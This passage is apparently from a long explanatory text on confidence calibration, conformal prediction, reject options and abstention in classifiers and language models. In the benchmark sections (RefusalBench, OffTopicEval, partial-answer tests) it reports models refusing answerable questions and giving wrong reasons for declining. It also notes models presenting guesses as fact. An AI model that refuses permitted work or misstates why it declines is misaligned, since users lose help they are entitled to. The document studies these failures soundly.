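Lehmann and colleagues found the same with current models for satellite images. They took 16 *encoders*, networks that turn an image into features, and trained a final layer on each to classify land and scenes. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. On clear images, average accuracy was 84 per cent and the ECE was below 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34 per cent at the middle level of cloud and 15 per cent at the highest. Confidence fell far less, so almost every model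 became overconfident.

They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images, as a developer with no cloudy ones would have to. At the middle level of cloud, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs.

The lower figure for encoders trained on ordinary photographs is surprising, since they have learned less about satellite images. One possible reason is that the specialised encoders produce nearly the same features for a cloudy image as for a clear one, so the final layer's confidence falls little. Stable features would be useful if they still identified the scene, but here they lost as much information as the other encoders' features did. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation across encoders that also differ in size and design, and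 one encoder with stable features was the least overconfident of all.

Setting aside the least confident 10 per cent of predictions for a person to review should make the rest more accurate, but this benefit shrank to nothing as the corruption grew stronger. A *Gaussian-process* version of the final layer roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The corruptions were synthetic. The researchers also did not retrain the encoders, so models adapted more thoroughly might behave differently.

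### When the correction makes things worse

Some newer neural networks are underconfident on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones, all pretrained on a very large image collection. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2 per cent of the time, but its confidence scores were too low, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 per cent, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

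Shifted data usually raise confidence relative to accuracy. In the older models this added to existing overconfidence, and on a newly collected version of ImageNet their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051. In the newer models it partly offset existing underconfidence, and their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

Temperature scaling removes that protection. On familiar images it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But on the two most severe levels of artificial corruption, it raised the ECE of EVA, another newer model, by 0.018 and 0.034. The other three correction methods tested also left EVA worse off than no correction at these levels. An invented case shows how this happens:

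| | Share right | Confidence without correction | Confidence with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 87% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Shifted images | 70% | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The correction eliminates the gap of 0.09 on the familiar images but increases the gap on the shifted images from 0.02 to 0.11.

The newer models' advantage did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and found that every model's calibration worsened when the images were corrupted. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, not from the networks' design. If so, the shifted photographs in the earlier tests were closer to the newer models' training data than to the older models'.

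Temperature scaling can still help a great deal on shifted data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, report these results for classifiers with ordinary training:

| Test images | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images from other regions (FMoW) | 0.419 | 0.057 |
| Corrupted small photographs in 100 classes | 0.412 | 0.133 |
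| Corrupted Tiny ImageNet | 0.258 | 0.362 |
| Office-Home, familiar visual styles | 0.186 | 0.031 |
| Office-Home, a new visual style | 0.365 | 0.151 |

The last two rows suggest that the results vary so much because the models differed in how well calibrated they were on familiar data. The classifier was already overconfident on familiar styles, and scaling removed most of that error. It removed a similar amount on the new style but left an error of 0.151, most of which probably came from the shift. The satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested were well calibrated on clear images, so a temperature fitted on those images had almost nothing to correct. The classifier for Tiny ImageNet may have been underconfident on familiar images, as EVA was.

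### Training methods and ensembles

Most of these tests used artificial corruptions. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner or wildlife photographs from new locations. They compared *post-hoc* methods, which adjust a trained model's output, with methods that change how the model is trained.

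Two changes to training worked well together. *Label smoothing* sets the target for the right label slightly below 1, and *entropy regularisation* rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly. Without post-hoc correction, models trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them their ECE was half that of models trained the ordinary way. After post-hoc correction, no training method was consistently better than the ordinary one.

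Adding foreign images to the calibration data, in this case close-up photographs of textures, made a larger difference. There were about a tenth as many textures as ordinary calibration images, yet they improved calibration under shift for single models with every post-hoc method tested, even on medical tasks unrelated to textures. Temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. The worked example suggests that the textures help because foreign examples push the temperature up, which lowers confidence on everything. This also explains why calibration on familiar images often got worse.

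Ensembles were better calibrated than single models under shift, whichever post-hoc method the researchers used. The best results came from scaling each network separately before averaging the predictions, and from leaving out the textures, which often made ensembles worse. In the satellite study, ensembles helped only partly. For one encoder, they lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the middle level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the highest. Those ensembles combined five final layers on the same encoder, while Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks. When five layers receive the same misleading features, their predictions have less room to differ.

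### What the improved methods assume about new data

Methods that report larger gains rely on some knowledge of how the data will change. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, assume that developers have unlabelled examples of the new data and that the shift is purely covariate, so the correct labels for any given input stay the same. They prove that calibration then carries over exactly when, at each confidence level $s$,

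$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[P(Y\mid X)\mid S=s]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[P(Y\mid X)\mid S=s].$$

For a classifier to stay calibrated, inputs that receive the same confidence must have the same average chance of belonging to each class in the old data and the new. It can therefore stay calibrated when night photographs become more common, if its confidence in them was already right. The worked example fails this condition because inputs given a confidence of 0.9 had a 90 per cent chance of being classified correctly in the old data and 75 per cent in the new.

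Dong and colleagues turn the difference between the two sides into an extra training loss. A small network trained on handwritten digits had an ECE of 0.619 on photographs of house numbers, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.613. The new loss lowered it to 0.215, which is still a large error. Training with labels for the photographs lowered it to 0.010. The method has to estimate $P(Y\mid X)$ with a part of the network trained on the old labels, so it may inherit the mistakes it is meant to correct.

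Zhang and colleagues use no examples of the new data, but they assume that a shift mostly alters fine visual detail. They remove such detail from some of the training images so that the classifier relies more on shapes. On its own, this made a classifier's confidence scores too low and raised its ECE on familiar images to 0.115. They therefore also compute how each training step would change the calibration error on unfiltered images, and remove any part of the step that would increase it. With this addition, the ECE on familiar images was 0.007. On corrupted small photographs in ten classes, the full method had an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.235 for ordinary training.

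Whether AugMix, an older method that trains on randomly distorted images, improves calibration depends on the kind of shift. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.235 to 0.110 on corrupted photographs, but raised it from 0.122 to 0.170 on tissue images from a different hospital.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of labels in place of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. A common version has four steps:

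1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each example the score $s_i = 1-p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is high if the classifier gave the right label a low probability.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, and let $q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score.
4. For a new input $x$, return every label $k$ for which $1-p_k(x)\le q$.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10 per cent, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $q$ is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A blurred photograph with 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog" gets both labels, and a clear one with 0.95 for "cat" gets only that one. The guarantee is

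$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set of labels. It holds if the examples and the new input are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This is true if they all come independently from the same source. Ignoring ties, the new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, the set contains the right label. The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is, although a poor one will produce larger sets.

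The 90 per cent coverage that the developer asks for is again an average, so it allows 99 per cent for cats and 81 per cent for dogs if the two are equally common. The guarantee also fails when foreign inputs arrive. If the sets contain the right label for 900 of 1,000 familiar inputs and for none of 200 foreign ones, coverage drops to 75 per cent. An airplane that scores 0.95 for "cat" gets a set containing only that label, which looks to a user like the most certain kind of answer.

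Weighting can repair coverage under covariate shift. Each calibration example counts in proportion to

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is how much more common such inputs are in the new data. The new input also receives a weight and counts as if it had the highest possible score. Suppose a calibration set has 900 day photographs and 100 night ones, and the sets contain the right label for 94 per cent of the first kind and 54 per cent of the second. Overall coverage is 90 per cent. If half of the new photographs are taken at night, it falls to 74 per cent. Each night photograph now gets a weight of 5 and each day photograph a weight of 5/9, so the difficult night scores count for more. This raises $q$ and makes the sets larger until average coverage returns to 90 per cent.

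Weighting makes the 1,000 examples only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. The developer also has to estimate the weights, and Dong and colleagues note that weighting methods become unstable when the ratio is very large. If the calibration set contains no night photographs, weighting cannot help, because there are none to give extra weight to. No choice of weights can cover the airplane, because its label is not on the list.

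### Confidence from language models

A language model can give two kinds of confidence. One is the probability it assigns to its answer, such as option B in a multiple-choice question, which developers can rescale as they would a classifier's. The other is a statement in the reply, such as "I'm 90 per cent sure". The model generates that statement as text, so it may not match the probability.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the first kind in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. As they trained several models, calibration error reached its minimum early and then grew, while accuracy improved only slightly. They therefore kept an early copy of the model and penalised the final model for departing from the copy's predictions. A second penalty was based on how close each example's features in the early copy were to the average features for each answer. They trained Llama3-8B on easy science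 questions and tested it on three other sets.

| Test questions | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, with the early copy | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with the early copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 0.183 | 0.093 | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Other science questions (SciQ) | 0.067 | 0.025 | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 0.254 | 0.125 | 72.1% | 73.1% |

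The method cut the error by roughly half or more, but lowered accuracy by about two points on the harder science questions. It still left a noticeable gap on the least similar set. Every question included a correct option, so the results do not show how confident the model would be if all the options were wrong.

Aggarwal's share-price experiment is one test of the confidence that models state in words, because the outcomes were close to unpredictable. The models were overconfident, but only moderately. If an event has an even chance, stating a probability $p$ gives an expected squared error of $0.25+(p-0.5)^2$. The models' average error of 0.281 is what someone would get by stating about 68 per cent for the result of every coin toss. Stating 90 per cent each time would give 0.41.

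Models often leave out their uncertainty when nobody asks for a number, as they did when they presented guesses about videos as fact. Even an accurate statement of confidence can refer to the wrong question. The model that assumed the dog weighed 20 kilograms could justifiably report 99 per cent confidence in its answer, since 20 × 5 is 100. In the notation used for the scanner, that confidence applies to $f(\pi(r))$, the answer to the substituted question, but the owner reads it as confidence in the answer to $r$. If the 99 per cent were rescaled, the owner still would not know that the model had assumed a weight.

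## Ways to make the gap visible, and what they cost

### When to withhold an answer

A system can avoid a wrong answer by giving none. A *reject option* adds "no answer" to a classifier's possible outputs, and C.-K. Chow described the best rule for using it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing and withholding the answer costs $d$. If the top label has a probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average. The system should therefore withhold its answer when $1-p>d$, or

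$$p < 1-d.$$

The developer has to choose $d$. If a mislabelled pet photograph costs €2 to correct and a person can check one for 20 cents, then $d = 0.20/2 = 0.1$, and the classifier should answer only when $p$ is at least 0.9. If a check cost more than €1, the classifier should always answer, because the more likely of two labels has a probability of at least 0.5. The penalised grading that Kalai and colleagues propose is the same rule, with $d=1-t$.

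The rule depends only on whether the classifier's estimated probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above the threshold of 0.8. But the estimate has to be on the correct side. When the pet classifier labels the airplane a cat with 0.95 confidence, the apparent cost of answering is 0.05, so the classifier answers, and the real cost is 1. A threshold of 0.96 would reject the airplane, but also every cat that scores below 0.96.

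*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes two reasons to withhold an answer. *Ambiguity rejection* covers inputs whose label is hard to determine, such as a blurred cat, and *novelty rejection* covers inputs unlike the training data, such as an airplane when the classifier was trained only on animals. Most classifiers learn how likely each label is for a given input but not how common such inputs are, so their confidence is useful only for ambiguity rejection. A separate detector can reject novel inputs, but if it doesn't use the classifier's output, it usually can't identify the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

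### Risk and coverage

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that a system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If input $i$ has confidence $c_i$, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then at threshold $\tau$

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,c_i\ge\tau}e_i}{\#\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}}.$$

A *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. In this invented example, a well-calibrated classifier labels 1,000 pet photographs, then labels the same set with 100 airplane photographs added. It gives each airplane photograph a confidence of 0.98.

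| Lowest confidence accepted | Pets only: coverage | Pets only: risk | With airplanes: coverage | With airplanes: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 9.7% | 100% | 17.9% |
| 0.90 | 85% | 4.4% | 86% | 14.4% |
| 0.98 | 60% | 2.0% | 64% | 16.0% |

A stricter threshold always lowers the risk when the inputs are only pets. When the airplanes are included, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 increases the risk, because it removes 250 pets, most of them correctly labelled, and no airplanes.

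The method works well on familiar data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on small photographs in ten classes, then used 1,000 labelled images to choose a threshold with an error target of 5 per cent. The network answered 84.82 per cent of 10,000 test images and got 2.05 per cent of those wrong, compared with 7.08 per cent when it answered all of them. These figures imply that it withheld about 1,520 answers, of which about 980, or roughly two thirds, were right.

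The error was well below the target because the threshold had to satisfy a cautious statistical bound, which allowed for luck in the calibration sample and for the comparison of 315 candidate rules. Even a rule that made no errors on the calibration images had to accept at least 171 of them to be certified at 5 per cent, since 171 is the smallest $m$ for which $0.95^m \le 0.05/315$. The guarantee covers only images from the same source as the calibration set, and the experiment used one network and no images from other sources.

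*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) examined shifted data, including cancer images from a different hospital. As the shift grew stronger, abstention separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not fix this problem. It cannot fix it when there are only two labels, because dividing every logit by the same constant leaves the inputs in the same order of confidence.

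### Showing which request the system answered

A system can show the user which request it answered, as the weather page does when it names the city. A car search could print "Condition: used" above its results, so a buyer who asked for certified pre-owned cars would notice the change. The main advantage over a confidence threshold is that this works even when the system does not detect a problem.

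The restatement has to come from the part of the system that did the work. A language model might repeat "certified pre-owned" to the user and still send `used` to the service, so the software should print the actual call. In the people-search example, even that would not have been enough, because the call included the company size and only the service could have reported that it ignored the value. A model might also write "based on your chest X-ray" when no image arrived. The upload program could count the files it received and print that number beside the answer. The Xerox encoder could not have reported the digit it replaced, because it kept no record of it.

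Restating a request takes little computation, but users have to read an extra line every time. Because the line often shows no change, they may stop reading it.

### Saying why there is no answer

An empty result can mean that no record matches the request or that the service does not recognise a term in it. The caller needs to respond differently to "no people found" and "unknown department: engineering". A service can reliably tell these cases apart if it has a list of legal values, and listing those values in the schema also helped the caller choose the right one. Separate messages would not have helped the car buyer, because `used` is a legal value and the search found cars.

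A language model has no such list for questions about a text, so it has to work out the reason itself. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and passages to create six kinds of fault, including missing information, contradictions and false premises. A model could answer or give a code for the fault, and some alterations were mild enough that it should still have answered.

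GPT-4o declined all but 4.3 per cent of the faulty cases based on a single passage, but it also declined more than 60 per cent of the answerable ones. It named the right fault 54.1 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the single-passage cases, declining for the right reason in 73.0 per cent of the faulty ones, but its rate fell to 36.1 per cent when there were several documents. A wrong reason can mislead the user. Someone told that a passage lacks the answer will look for another passage, which won't help if the question has a false premise.

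### Declaring what a system is for

Developers can also state in advance which inputs a system covers. For models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that coordinates chemical-safety rules, asks developers to define a *domain of applicability*. This might list the types of molecule and ranges of properties for which the predictions hold.

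Software can check an input against such a domain before the model runs. A check against the usual range of blood glucose readings would catch most values entered in the wrong units, even if the classifier is highly confident about them. It would not catch inputs inside the domain that the model never learned, like the rare European traffic sign that Hodge and colleagues describe. Domain checks also block some correct answers, since a model that has learned $y=x^2$ is correct at 15 even if its declared range ends at 10. A declaration that appears only in a manual has the same weakness as Xerox's warning.

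Companies declare an assistant's domain in its *system prompt*, the instructions that come before a conversation. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models stay within that domain. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, such as one that books medical appointments, and asked each assistant questions within its purpose and general-knowledge questions outside it. They also disguised the outside questions. In one case, the appointment assistant refused to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction, but answered 17/2 when the request called the number a patient's "transaction" in a compliance audit.

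The table gives results for English. The first column shows false abstentions and the other two show correct ones.

| Model | Suitable questions refused | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
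| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 26.9% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 kept to their assigned purpose and rarely refused questions they should have answered, while GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of such questions. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that misses obvious off-topic questions cannot be trusted with complex rules. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku complicate this argument, because it refused far more of the disguised off-topic questions than of the obvious ones.

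The models could often answer the off-topic questions correctly, as with the fraction, so in most of these failures the model broke a rule without misleading anybody. The test measures whether a model stays within a declared boundary, which is easier to define than the limit of its abilities.

The researchers also tried instructing the model to rewrite the question in its shortest form before responding. This restatement is meant to help the model answer, and it may work by removing wording that obscures the question.

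| Model | Suitable questions refused, before and after | Disguised questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% → 1.6% | 63.4% → 74.5% |
| Phi-4 | 4.9% → 9.2% | 27.8% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% → 8.6% | 4.2% → 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% → 18.1% | 37.3% → 70.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% → 7.3% | 18.2% → 19.5% |

Four of the five models refused many more disguised questions but also refused more of the suitable ones. Gemma refused fewer suitable questions, but its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions also fell, from 94.2 to 63.8 per cent.

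### Less specific answers

A system that is unsure of the details can give a broader answer instead of declining. If a model's guesses at Einstein's date of birth have different days but the same year, 1879, it can answer "1879". Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to do this. For each question about when or where a famous person was born or died, they collected 20 answers from the model and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported. They then trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common.

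Their scoring extends the choice in Chow's rule to several levels of detail. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A correct date scores according to how much it narrows down a span of 1,000 years:

$$G=\frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000\times 365)},$$

where $w$ is the width of the answer in years. The right day scores 1, the right year 0.54 and the right century 0.18. If a model is certain of the year and gives the right day with probability $p$, naming the day scores $2p-1$ on average. That exceeds 0.54 only when $p$ is above 0.77, so a model that is 70 per cent sure of the day should give only the year.

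Training raised the accuracy of all four models on dates, for example from 61.0 to 70.1 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. Results for places were mixed. On question types absent from training, Gemma 4 31B answered 36.2 per cent correctly, up from 25.4, but it also guessed more. The untrained model's answer scored higher in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

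Broader answers help when a model's guesses disagree, but not when they agree on something false. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses about a mole it had never seen, so a rule requiring 16 matching answers out of 20 would usually have accepted the diagnosis. The broader answer "a skin disease" would have been just as unfounded.

### Asking the user

A clarifying question suits requests that leave out something the user knows, such as the dog's weight. Chow's rule can also be used to decide when to ask, if $d$ represents how bad an interruption is and the user's reply would settle the matter. Suppose a manager asks for sales "last quarter" and there is a 30 per cent chance that she means the financial quarter rather than the calendar quarter. If an interruption is a tenth as bad as a wrong report, the assistant should ask. If the chance is only 5 per cent, it should answer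 and state which quarter it used.

A clarifying question can also hide the gap if it offers only the terms the system has. An assistant that asks whether the engineers work in `it` or `product` needs to offer "neither" as well. Otherwise it restricts the user much as softmax restricts the airplane to "cat" or "dog". Asking also depends on the model detecting the ambiguity, and the models that Su and Cardie tested seldom asked. When another program sent the request, there may be nobody to answer.

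Sometimes one answer can cover every reading of a request. If a system answers "5 milligrams for each kilogram the dog weighs", it doesn't have to guess the dog's weight or ask the owner for it.

### Requests that are only partly supported

Declining a whole request is too blunt when only part of it is unsupported. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, tested such cases with questions about photographs. One question asked a model to describe the tool a barber was using and to perform the shave. The right response describes the razor and explains that the model cannot shave anyone.

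The table shows how often models responded correctly to impossible tasks, to impossible tasks combined with an answerable part, and to fully answerable questions. Scores in the last column fall when a model needlessly abstains or leaves out part of an answer.

| Model | Impossible task alone | Impossible task with an answerable part | Fully answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25% | 22% | 95% |
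| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 12% | 82% |
| InternVL3-2B | 18% | 2% | 77% |
| InternVL3-2B, trained without fully answerable examples | 99% | 85% | 38% |
| InternVL3-2B, trained with some | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| InternVL3-2B, with a further stage of rewards | 100% | 90% | 70% |

The three trained versions scored almost equally on the impossible tasks, but the version trained without answerable examples failed on most ordinary questions (last column). Training on missing images had a similar drawback. Instructions also helped. Gemini's score on the combined requests rose from 12 to 91 per cent when the prompt explained when to correct, hedge or decline.

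Correctly abstaining from one part of a question can lead a model to leave out other parts of the answer. When asked for the shape of a spice jar and the brand on its label, a trained model answered that it could not read the brand but never gave the shape. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human judgements in about 95 per cent of the cases that people checked.

### Removing an input to see whether it matters

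Testers can check for substitution without access to a system's internals. In a *removal test*, they send the same request with and without one input or condition and compare the outputs. Li and colleagues did this with search conditions, and Asadi and colleagues with images. A tester could also delete "PlayStation" from the question about the Spider-Man game. If the assistant makes the same call and gives the same answer, the word had no effect.

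An unchanged output does not prove a fault, because the added condition may be redundant. If a search for lawyers in Paris already returns only people in France, adding "in France" should not change the results. The test is more informative when the tester knows that the answer should change. Muhamed and colleagues therefore started with questions that leading models answered correctly with the passages intact, then removed a necessary fact. A model that still answered had to be using something other than the passage. They also made milder alterations, and a model that declined to answer after those was too cautious.

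A changed output does not prove that the system handled the condition correctly, as the certified pre-owned cars showed. The test also cannot reveal missing inputs, such as the arrival dates that were never in the shop's database.

The result can depend on how the tester removes the input. In the video experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Terra declined far more often when given a blank video than when given no video, though the two conditions used different questions. Many language models also give different answers to identical requests, so the tester has to repeat the request both with and without the input. If a model contradicts itself in 3 of 10 identical runs, one changed answer after removal is weak evidence that the input mattered.

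### Whether people notice the warning

These designs help only if people act differently when they see them, and the tests above graded the replies without giving anyone a decision to make. Ellinger and Groh asked two annotators to compare the specificity of 200 pairs of answers. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators agreed on 68 per cent of the pairs, even though they could see both answers and had been told to look for the difference. A reader who sees only "1879" may not realise that the model was unsure of the day, so "I know only the year" would be a clearer warning.

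The WildChat logs offer weak evidence from ordinary use. Users who asked for pictures, and were often refused, did not ask again. But the replies were not assigned at random, so the refusals may not be the reason.

Hendrickx and colleagues list greater trust among the benefits of a reject option, but more trust is useful only if people rely more on right answers than on wrong ones. An experiment could measure this by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers, showing the warning to a random half of the participants, and recording which answers each person acts on. If the warning makes people reject right answers as often as wrong ones, it has only made them more cautious. But people may reasonably start to ignore the warnings if they learn that most are false alarms. In the earlier example, only about one in thirteen of the detector's flags was genuine.
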